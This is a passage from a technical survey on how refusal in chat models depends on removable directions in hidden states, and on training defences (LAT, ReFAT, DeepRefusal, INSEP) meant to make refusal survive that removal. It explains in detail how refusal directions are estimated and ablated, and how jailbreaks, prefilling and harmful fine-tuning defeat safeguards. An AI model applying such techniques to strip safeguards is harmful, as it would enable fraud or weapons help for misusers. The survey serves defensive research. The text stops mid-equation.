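# Training defences that keep a model's safety from depending on one removable direction

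## How refusal can depend on one direction

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. In many models, this refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction makes the model answer harmful requests but otherwise leaves it working about as well as before. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several training methods meant to make refusal survive this removal, and nearly all of them are based on the same account of how refusal works inside a model.

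### Hidden states and refusal training

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers for every token, the token's hidden state. In a model with seven billion parameters that vector typically has about four thousand entries. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes two updates and adds them to what was already there:

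$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$. The update $a^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Every layer reads from and adds to the running sum, called the residual stream, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

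Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions. During fine-tuning, they teach it to refuse harmful requests by training it on example refusals or by rewarding refusals over compliant answers. The training objective concerns only the model's output. Coalson and Hong (2026) point out in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that this objective does not constrain how the model organises refusal internally, so it does not guarantee a backup mechanism for refusal.

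### Finding, adding and removing a direction

Models often represent a concept as a direction in hidden-state space: the more the concept applies, the further the state extends that way. The usual estimate of the direction for refusal is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the hidden state at the same layer near the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

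$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Write $\hat{r}$ for the same vector scaled to length 1. Two interventions then test whether the direction matters to refusal.

$$\text{adding: } h' = h + r \qquad\qquad \text{removing: } h' = h - (\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

The product $\hat{r}\cdot h$ measures how far the state extends along the direction, and removal subtracts that component from the state. If adding $r$ to the states of harmless prompts makes the model refuse them, and removing it from the states of harmful prompts weakens refusal, then $r$ is a refusal direction. Some papers call it the refusal feature and call its removal ablation. Removal built permanently into the weights is called abliteration.

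Consider a model whose states have three dimensions. Suppose harmful prompts produce the average state (3, 1, 2) and harmless ones (0, 1, 2). The difference in means, $r$, is (3, 0, 0), and the unit vector in that direction, $\hat{r}$, is (1, 0, 0). A harmful prompt with state (3, 1, 2) has a component of 3 along $\hat{r}$, and removing that component leaves (0, 1, 2). Any later part of the model that reads only the first coordinate now gets 0, as it would from a harmless prompt, and no longer detects harm. The other two coordinates still carry the content of the request, so the model can still answer it. Adding $r$ to a harmless prompt's state of (0, 1, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), so the same part of the model detects harm in a harmless prompt.

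In the toy case, harmless states have a component of exactly zero along the direction, but in a real model they may not. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that the component is not zero for harmless prompts in Meta's Llama 3 8B, and that simply subtracting it degraded performance in small early experiments. They therefore subtract the component and then add back its average value for harmless prompts.

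### What removal does to real models

The founding result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and identified in each a single difference-in-means direction that passed both tests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

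How much refusal fell depended on the model family. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge model. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set with its own judge model, permanently removing the direction gave attack success rates of 78 to 84% for three Qwen models from Alibaba. For three Llama 2 models, the rates were 4 to 23% with the developer's default system prompt (the standing text that precedes a user's request) and 61 to 80% without it.

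Models mostly kept their other abilities after the direction was removed. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before permanent removal and 79.8 after. Scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and conspiracy theories, perhaps because its questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Llama 3 70B's score fell by 2.3 points. Arditi and colleagues described their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction. They also allowed that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself, a distinction that has since proved important.

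Later work found more than one direction that can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes gradient-based searches that found cones of directions, each able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for eleven categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, but steering along them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal (refusing harmless ones).

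Removing one direction can disable most of a model's refusals, even if other directions also contribute to refusal. Coalson and Hong removed only the difference-in-means direction from four models and gave each one 200 harmful prompts. Attack success rose from 1.0 to 66.5% on Llama 2 7B, from 2.5 to 92.0% on Llama 3 8B, from 2.0 to 91.0% on Gemma 2 2B and from 1.5 to 60.0% on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, however, a third or more of the prompts still failed to produce a harmful answer, so the single-direction account fits some models better than others. The evidence also comes from fairly small models released in 2023 and 2024, and Coalson and Hong left out models trained to reason before they answer, in which refusal may work differently.

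### The same narrowness in the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights responsible for safety in two Llama 2 chat models, a few months before the refusal direction became widely known. They scored each weight's importance for refusals and for ordinary instructions separately, then selected the weights that were important only for refusals, about 3% of the total. Setting these weights to zero in the 7B model raised attack success from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model.

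The separation was essential for preserving accuracy. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores, regardless of their other uses, refusal also vanished, but accuracy fell to about 35%. So safety shares some weights with general ability. It is fragile because a small portion of the weights serves safety only, and someone can find them.

Wei and colleagues reached a matching result for ranks. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces that each write along a single direction, and its rank is the smallest number of pieces needed. They found that fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, roughly 2.5%, were enough to carry the safety-specific part. This fits the hidden-state results, since a direction appears in the residual stream only because some weights write to it.

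They then tried freezing the safety-critical weights while fine-tuning the 7B model on ordinary instruction-following examples, which are harmless but known to erode refusal. Under the lightest fine-tuning, freezing about two thirds of those weights cut attack success from 53% to 23%. Under the heaviest, it made little difference: attack success was 89% with freezing and 94% without. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism. If they are right, protecting that mechanism will not be enough against an attacker who can keep training the model.

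### Four threat models

What an attacker can do depends on what the attacker can reach.

Adversarial prompts change only the text of a request, for example by rewording it, placing it inside a role-play or appending a string of tokens found by a search procedure. Anyone who can send messages to a model can use them, though some search procedures require access to the model's weights.

In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer in compliant words, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs the model can control how its reply begins, but a hosted service may not allow this.

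Direction removal subtracts the refusal direction from the hidden states as the model runs, or changes the weights so they never write to it. The attacker needs access to the model's internals, which in practice means a copy of the weights.

Harmful fine-tuning weakens or removes a released model's refusals by training it further on harmful examples. It requires the ability to update the model's weights.

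A developer who publishes a model's weights gives attackers everything the last two attacks require. Attackers can run the copy on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor or recall it. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than five dollars in computing. Closed models have some exposure too because, as Wei and colleagues note, vendors such as OpenAI offer fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers alter a model's weights without having a copy of them.

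Readers can learn little from a robustness claim unless they know which of these attacks it covers. For example, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against attackers who use only prompts, and explicitly excludes changes to the weights.

### Prompt attacks push against the same direction

A prompt attack doesn't change the hidden states directly, but it may have something in common with direction removal. The first evidence of this came from a single case. Arditi and colleagues appended one adversarial string to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B and measured the cosine similarity between the final hidden state and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It was high for the plain instructions and for the same instructions with a random string of equal length appended.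 With the adversarial string, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

Yu and colleagues widened the test to three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) and four attacks:

- GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string to append
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
- AutoDAN, a genetic search over prompts
- HumanJailbreaks, a set of handwritten templates

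For each attack, they took the requests on which it had succeeded and computed the average shift in hidden state from the plain request to the modified one. They then measured how similar that shift was to $-r$, the reverse of the refusal direction, at each layer. At every layer but the earliest, all four attacks moved the state against the refusal direction, with similarities well above those for a random comparison direction.

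That is only correlation, since a rewritten prompt changes the hidden state in many ways at once. So Yu and colleagues added a restoration test. They ran the successful attack prompts again, but held the component along $\hat{r}$ at its average value for plain harmful requests:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r} + \bar{c}\,\hat{r}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is that average. Attack success fell dramatically for all four attacks.

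Restoring the direction might also stop an attack that had worked by some other means, because pushing a state up the refusal direction can induce refusal whatever the prompt, as the yoga example shows. Yu and colleagues partly answer this objection with evidence that holding the component in place doesn't make the model refuse everything. Llama 3 8B scored 7.07 with the component held in place and 7.24 without on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten. The test is still stronger evidence that restoring the direction is enough to block these attacks than that they work only by suppressing it.

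Coalson and Hong found the same pattern with six attacks. The attacks reduced the cosine similarity between hidden states and the refusal direction by up to 83% compared with plain harmful prompts. They also ran a restoration test with a better control, on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received extra refusal training. An attack that scrambles word order succeeded on 82% of prompts and cut activity along the direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity reduced attack success to zero, while adding a random vector of equal length left it at 80%.

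Researchers therefore hoped that one defence might cover many attacks. Ordinary adversarial training generates attack prompts and teaches the model to refuse them, but a single prompt can take thousands of model evaluations to generate, and the next attack may look quite different. If the attacks all work by suppressing one direction, a developer can instead remove that direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which also found that the model's activations along the direction fell markedly under jailbreak prompts, treats removal as a simulation of the worst such a prompt could do. Yu and colleagues based their training method, ReFAT, on the same reasoning, and Coalson and Hong extended it to several directions in turn.

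The hope depends on how much the attacks have in common, and Chua and colleagues found less overlap. Following earlier work, they separated two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The harm direction, measured at the last token of the user's instruction, tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful. The refusal direction, measured at the formatting tokens that follow, tracks whether the model is about to refuse. An attack based on a persona suppressed only the refusal direction, while one that hid the request in code suppressed both. PAIR suppressed the harm direction but left the refusal direction active, and the model complied anyway. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) divides earlier findings in a similar way, into attacks that lower a harmfulness direction and attacks that lower refusal while harmfulness stays encoded.

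The result for PAIR seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that it pushed against refusal as the other attacks did. Part of the disagreement may come from where each group measured. Yu and colleagues took their direction at the last token of the user's turn and describe it as a predictor of harmfulness, so it may contain much of what Chua and colleagues count as the harm signal. The distinction between the harm signal and refusal matters in practice because a model that has learned to refuse without its refusal direction could still comply with a request that it did not detect as harmful.

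## How to test whether refusal is spread out

Researchers often say that these defences aim for "distributed" refusal. The word covers at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

The hidden state at one layer may contain several directions that each push the model towards refusing, so an attacker who removes one leaves the rest in place.

Refusal may also be spread over many layers. The residual stream carries signals from each layer to later ones, so even if the refusal signal appears at twenty layers, perhaps only one of them wrote it. Spreading refusal over layers protects a model only if later layers can rebuild the signal after an attacker erases it.

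Token positions matter because, in many models, refusal is determined at the end of the prompt and in the first few words of the answer. Prefilling exploits this by writing the start of the answer for the model. If refusal can also be triggered at later positions, the model can begin to comply and then stop.

Finally, a short fine-tuning run moves the model to a nearby point in weight space, the space of all values its weights could take. Tamper resistance requires the models at nearby points to refuse as well, and the released model's hidden states don't show whether they do.

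*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that made Llama 3.2 1B much more resistant to direction removal but hardly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. The paper scores the harm in a model's answers from 0 to 1. The worst direction-removal attack produced a harm score of 0.83 without the defence and 0.15 with it. After a short run of harmful fine-tuning, the scores were 0.73 without the defence and 0.72 with it.

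Their survey of earlier defences, together with Coalson and Hong's account of training-based methods, shows how much the aims vary:

| Defence | Attack it was built against | Kind of spread it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Prompt attacks, with direction removal standing in for them during training | Refusal that does not need one particular direction |
| DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* | Prompt attacks, prefilling and direction removal | Layers and token positions |
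| Latent adversarial training | Failures that developers did not foresee | Directions, as a hoped-for side effect |
| Fail-closed alignment | Prompt attacks | Several directions, each able to trigger refusal |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | Harmful fine-tuning | Layers, by removing harmful information throughout the model |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | Harmful fine-tuning | The surrounding region of weight space |
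| Extended-Refusal | Direction removal | Token positions across the answer |
| INSEP | Direction removal | No single direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts |

### Many directions do not make refusal redundant

Refusal is redundant if the model still refuses after losing any one of the components that carry it. A model can use several directions for refusal and still lack this redundancy.

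In a hypothetical example, a harmful prompt produces a state with a component of 2 along each of two perpendicular directions, while a harmless prompt produces 0 along both. One model refuses if either component exceeds 1. If one direction is removed, the other component is still 2, so the model still refuses. Another model refuses only if the sum of the components exceeds 3. The sum is 4 before any removal, but removing either direction reduces it to 2, and the model complies.

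These two models have identical hidden states and differ only in how later layers use them, so no measurement of the states alone can show that refusal is redundant. A tester has to change the states and see what the model does.

### Measuring the hidden states

Measuring the states is still a useful first step because it takes little compute. The simplest measurement is the share of variance in each component. A tester subtracts the states for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, stacks the differences in a matrix, and uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into perpendicular components. The square of each component's singular value measures how much of the variation that component accounts for. If one component accounts for nearly all the variation, the differences lie close to a single line.

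Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied this to three versions of Llama 2 7B. The first was Meta's chat model. They trained the second with adversarial disturbances to the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and the third with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the hidden states inside the model. Refusal was most concentrated in the third model, where the first two components accounted for about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the chat model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. The researchers had expected latent adversarial training to disperse refusal.

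The measure may include components unrelated to refusal, because harmful and harmless test prompts differ in topic and wording as well as in harm.

Stable rank puts the same information into one number. For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, it is

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 102/100, or 1.02. Values of 6, 6 and 6 give 108/36, or 3. The ordinary rank is 3 in both cases, because it counts nonzero singular values regardless of their size.

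In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) computes the stable rank of a matrix with one row for each harmful prompt. Each row is that prompt's hidden state minus the average hidden state for harmless prompts, so the average of the rows is the difference in means. If every harmful prompt shifts the state by about the same vector, one singular value dominates and the stable rank is close to 1. In a small OLMo 2 model, he found that more varied refusals were associated with higher stable rank and less effective removal attacks.

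When variance shares come from squared singular values, stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share. The figures from Abbas and colleagues imply a stable rank of about 2.0 for the chat model, 2.3 for the embedding-trained model and 1.9 for the one with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training raised the second component's share from about 5% to 20%, which looks like some movement towards a second direction, yet the stable rank fell because the first component's share grew too. A small component can also be important. With singular values of 10, 1 and 1, later layers could decide whether to refuse based on one of the small components and ignore the large one.

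### Adding directions one at a time

Adding a direction to the model's internal states on harmless prompts shows whether that direction can trigger refusal. Even if several directions can each do this, refusal of a real harmful prompt may still depend on all of them, so removing any one could stop it.

The size of the addition also matters. In the toy example, adding 2 along one direction makes the "either" model refuse a harmless prompt but leaves the "sum" model unaffected. Adding 4 makes both refuse. A large enough addition can therefore make a model without redundancy look as if it had two independent triggers.

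*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal. At the main strength used for Gemma 2 9B, adding any of these directions made the model refuse 92 to 100% of harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of harmless ones. Two directions can't differ much in their effect when both make the model refuse nearly everything. The researchers also tried weaker additions and found the same trade-off, so their conclusion doesn't depend only on these near-maximum refusal rates, although directions for some kinds of refusal unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

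### Removing a growing set

Joint removal is the most direct test of redundancy. The tester removes one direction, then two, then three, and measures how often attacks succeed after each removal. In the toy example, the "sum" model fails after the first removal and the "either" model after the second. A model with ten real backups would keep refusing until the last one was removed.

Coalson and Hong report the clearest case in which adding directions individually and removing them together give different results. In each of two versions of Llama 3 8B, five directions noticeably induced refusal when added alone. Removing all ten directions found in training together left attack success at 1% in one version but raised it to 97% in the other.

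A flat curve can look like redundancy even if none of the directions in the set carries refusal, because removing them would then leave refusal intact. The tester should therefore check first that each direction affects refusal on its own. Even then, joint removal covers only the directions in the set, so it can't rule out another direction whose loss would disable refusal.

### Estimating the direction again

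Training can move the refusal direction, so removing the direction found in the original model may be a weak test of the defence. The tester has to estimate the direction again on the defended model, as an attacker with access to its weights would.

Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own direction and tested the models on 520 harmful requests. The embedding-trained model still refused 38% of requests, the chat model 20% and the model with latent adversarial training 17%. The last of these had resisted directions taken from other models better than it resisted its own, so a test that used only the old direction would have recorded an improvement. The refusal rates follow the same order as the stable ranks, but three versions of one model are not much evidence, and the 95% intervals for the two lowest rates overlap.

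The result also depends on which prompts the tester uses to estimate the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports the share of previously refused requests that a model stopped refusing after a direction was removed. On Gemma 2 9B, the share was between 0 and 14% for directions estimated from a single kind of refusal, and 81% for a direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven kinds. On Llama 3 8B, it was 14 to 39% for the single-kind directions and 70% for the mixed one. A defence could therefore look strong in this test only because the tester's prompts were too similar.

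A more determined attacker would search for the direction by optimisation instead of taking an average. Brugere and colleagues let their simulated attackers choose the layer at which removal worked best, and some of their attacks remove more than one direction. But they acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. Until someone runs that test on a defence, we know only that it withstands the removal of particular estimates of the direction.

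### Testing layer by layer

A probe is a small classifier that predicts, from the hidden states at one layer, whether a prompt is harmful. Running one at every layer shows where this information is available, but not where the model uses it. The probe may also detect harmfulness rather than refusal.

Small samples make probes look better than they are. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted classifiers to ten prompts per category in states with 3,584 dimensions. They point out that any linear classifier can separate the categories perfectly with so few points in so many dimensions. They therefore used the classifiers only to find candidate directions and relied on interventions for evidence. A sound test of a probe uses prompts held out of training and compares the probe with one trained on shuffled labels.

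Brugere and colleagues use a narrower measure at each layer, the separability of the two kinds of prompt along the difference in means:

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the component along the direction for each kind of prompt. If the means are 6 and 0 and both variances are 1, $d$ is 36/2, or 18. If the means are 1 and 0 with the same variances, $d$ is 0.5 and the two groups largely overlap. A low value means that this direction no longer separates the prompts. If the model still refuses, something else must separate them, possibly other directions.

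Removing directions layer by layer tests whether the model uses them, as well as whether they are present. Abbas and colleagues found that the same middle layer was the most vulnerable in all three versions of Llama 2 7B, so latent adversarial training had not spread refusal across layers to any great extent. Khindkar and Povarova removed features linked to harmful content at three depths in Gemma 2 9B and scored compliance from 0 to 5. Compliance with harmful prompts rose by only 0.05 at an early layer, but by 0.85 at a middle layer and 0.75 at a late one. At the late layer, the removal also changed responses to questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. They had only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

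### Controls

Any large enough change to the hidden states may alter a model's behaviour, so each intervention needs a random one of the same size for comparison. Khindkar and Povarova gave Gemma 2 9B 50 harmless questions while strengthening refusal-related features. The model refused 8 when they strengthened features linked to harmful content and 7 when they strengthened features linked to questions about the model itself. Random features of matched strength caused no refusals in 150 trials.

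Garbled output can distort results either way. When Khindkar and Povarova added a direction at a late layer, every answer was garbled at one strength, although additions at the middle layer left the text coherent. After a removal attack, garbled answers can make a model look safe, because a harm judge gives nonsense a low score. Brugere and colleagues therefore check whether answers are coherent, whether they address the question and whether the model refuses harmless requests. Gemma 2 2B with AMRA, a defence that disguises the refusal signal, had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question. Llama 3.2 1B with latent adversarial training scored 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests.

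How a tester counts refusals also affects the result. In one of Khindkar and Povarova's removal tests, a phrase-matching program recorded a fall in refusals from 100% to 35%. When a judge model classified outright refusals and evasive answers separately, most of the change was from refusal to evasion, and only 10% of the answers after removal were neither.

### What undefended models show

Removal and addition tests don't establish that a refusal direction is unique. Arditi and colleagues used these tests to support their claim that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found many other directions that pass the same tests.

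They searched for directions with gradients instead of averaging hidden states. Their search rewarded a direction for three effects: removing it should make the model answer harmful prompts, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. They then extended the search to whole regions. A concept cone, in their sense, is the set

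$$\left\{ \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0 \right\}$$

without the zero vector, where the vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another and every direction in the set controls refusal. With two such vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, and found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, though more slowly in larger Qwen models.

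Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because those layers compute non-linear functions of the whole state. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the hidden state's cosine similarity with the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition, each with an attack success rate well above that of a random vector.

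When the researchers removed these independent directions together from Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional direction, and with four removed it exceeded the success rate from removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain. Prompts could also suppress the independent directions. Adversarial strings optimised to suppress one of them succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing it directly.

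Coalson and Hong object that this multiplicity gives no protection, since removing one direction is still enough to disable refusal. The two papers don't conflict on cones, because a direction belongs in a cone only if removing it alone makes the model answer. A five-dimensional cone therefore provides many ways to break refusal and is not evidence of backups. The toy "sum" model has such a cone but no redundancy. Removing any direction in the quarter-plane between its two axes leaves a sum of at most 2, below the threshold of 3, and adding 4 along any of these directions makes the model refuse a harmless prompt.

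The independent directions are more interesting because they might be backups, though the joint-removal curve suggests that they mostly aren't. If any one of them were enough to sustain refusal, attack success would stay low until nearly all had been removed. Instead it rises steadily, as one would expect if the model adds their contributions together, with borderline requests getting through after one removal and flagrant ones after several. Wollschläger and colleagues see the rise as evidence of distinct mechanisms. That may be right, but the model could still be adding together the contributions of distinct mechanisms. They also note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding fully separate ones.

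Coalson and Hong infer from the success of a single removal that the model has no working redundancy, which goes slightly too far. The difference in means is an average, and removing it can suppress several components at once. In the toy example, it runs diagonally between the two axes, so removing it turns the harmful state (2, 2) into (0, 0). This defeats even the "either" model, which can survive the loss of either axis alone. Their result shows that undefended models have a direction whose removal disables much of their refusal. That is the important fact for a developer worried about attackers, because averaging finds the direction easily, but it doesn't show how the underlying components are organised.

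*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* studies eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests the model lacks the ability to fulfil, and requests too vague to answer. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular, yet steering with any of them had almost the same effect. To explain this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a style or subject. On this account, each direction combines the shared core with a different mix of other features, and the choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses.

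Khindkar and Povarova found the same effect on wording in a more controlled test. They took ten requests about the model itself, which Gemma 2 9B already refused, and added the direction for harmful content. The model still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of equal size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16.

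The findings of a common core and of several independent mechanisms may be compatible, because much of the difference comes from what each group measured. *There Is More to Refusal* compares angles between averages for different kinds of request. Wollschläger and colleagues looked within harmful requests for directions that do not disturb one another. They also found that perpendicular directions can still affect one another, which explains how wide angles can coexist with a common mechanism. Neither group ran the other's test. Removing the common features and then searching again for independent directions would show whether any mechanism lies outside the core.

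The results for single directions are harder to reconcile. *There Is More to Refusal* found that a direction estimated from ordinary safety prompts overturned only 14% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, whereas Coalson and Hong found that removing a single direction sharply raised attack success across the four models they tested. The prompts explain some of the difference, because the 14% comes from a pool that mixes all kinds of refusal. But *There Is More to Refusal* also reports that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left only about 30 to 50% of the other kinds in place, which would imply a much higher figure for the pool. The advantage of the mixed direction is probably real, because it held in all three models that paper tested, but the exact rates for single directions are less certain.

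## Training the model to refuse while its hidden states are disturbed

To defend against attackers who switch off refusal by changing a model's hidden states, developers can make similar changes during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the change. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the most damaging change. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) remove the refusal direction instead.

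### Searching for the worst disturbance

Adversarial training normally alters a model's input. This is awkward with text because it consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly by following a gradient. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) disturbed the hidden states instead. They argued that there are far too many possible prompts to search, but that deeper layers represent prompts more abstractly, so disturbing those layers may trigger a failure without finding the prompt that would cause it. Some of the disturbed states may not correspond to any real prompt, which would make the training stricter than necessary.

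Split the model at one layer, so that $f$ turns a prompt $x$ into hidden states and $g$ turns those states into an answer. LAT then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired answer $y_i$. The inner step searches for the disturbance $\delta_i$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that raises this loss the most. The outer step changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the desired answer despite the disturbance. Both steps use gradients, and the search must restart for each batch because the model keeps changing.

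The largest model Casper and colleagues tested was Llama 2 7B, where they disturbed layer 4 of 32. They first trained it on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, including planted trigger words that made it produce nonsense, and then fine-tuned it on desirable text alone. On one dataset, latent adversarial training gave a better trade-off between forgetting harmful text and retaining harmless text than disturbing the embeddings did. On another, the methods were hard to tell apart. Results for the planted triggers went in opposite directions on the two datasets, and some versions of the training entrenched the triggers.

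Casper and colleagues used the disturbances to stand in for failures that developers had not foreseen. Making the model resist the disturbances themselves was not the goal. They did not test jailbreaks, and their stated threat model excludes attackers who can access the hidden states.

### Aiming the search at harmful answers

The original search only pushes the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pushed it towards a particular bad one. For each harmful request they had a refusal $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$. The search minimises

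$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(y^- \mid x,\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-P(y^+ \mid x,\delta)\big)$$

and the weight update minimises the same expression with the two answers swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y^+ \mid x,\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-P(y^- \mid x,\delta)\big)$$

Suppose each answer is a single word, and a disturbance gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8 and the refusal 0.1. The attack loss is then about 0.33 and the defence loss about 3.9, so the weight update has a large error to correct. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations with no disturbance, keeps the model useful. In the jailbreak experiments, the search for disturbances covered four layers at once and only the prompt's tokens.

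The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and the researchers combined it with GCG.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

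Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the fall in attack success, except under PAIR, where it made attacks succeed more often. The last column combines LAT with disturbances to the embeddings. The Llama 3 experiments didn't include a model trained with embedding disturbances alone, so we can't tell how much LAT itself contributed. The combined training lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the targeted search with the original untargeted one, robustness was similar or slightly worse against most attacks and much worse against prefilling and GCG.

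These percentages also depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 8.9% with the judge used for the table, but 54.0% with the HarmBench judge. The ordering of the defences stayed broadly the same, but the rates in this table are not comparable with those from papers that used another judge.

LAT took little compute by the standards of its time. The combined method needed nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, whereas R2D2, which runs a GCG search during training, needed more than 6,500 times as many.

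Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind harmful behaviour instead of suppressing it, and wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. Their experiments on unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a model, suggest that removal was at best partial. After brief retraining on the deleted material, models unlearned with LAT recovered 59.9% of the performance they had lost, while models unlearned without it recovered 74.7%.

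None of those experiments removed the refusal direction, but Yu and colleagues later removed it from the Llama 3 8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The attack succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% on Meta's original model, so LAT had helped only a little.

### ReFAT: removing the direction instead of searching

The inner search is the compute-heavy part of LAT, because each step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. ReFAT skips this search. If removing the refusal direction comes close to the worst possible disturbance, the developer can apply that removal directly.

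Yu and colleagues tested this premise on HarmBench requests that the models refused. They disturbed the hidden states with the refusal direction or with one of 99 random vectors of equal length, and ranked the disturbances by how far each shifted the model from refusal towards compliance. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked close to the worst. The comparison is weak, since a random vector in four thousand dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction that matters, and a gradient search might well find a more damaging disturbance. But the premise doesn't have to hold exactly for ReFAT to work, as long as removing the refusal direction does enough damage to be worth training against.

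The training loss has three terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
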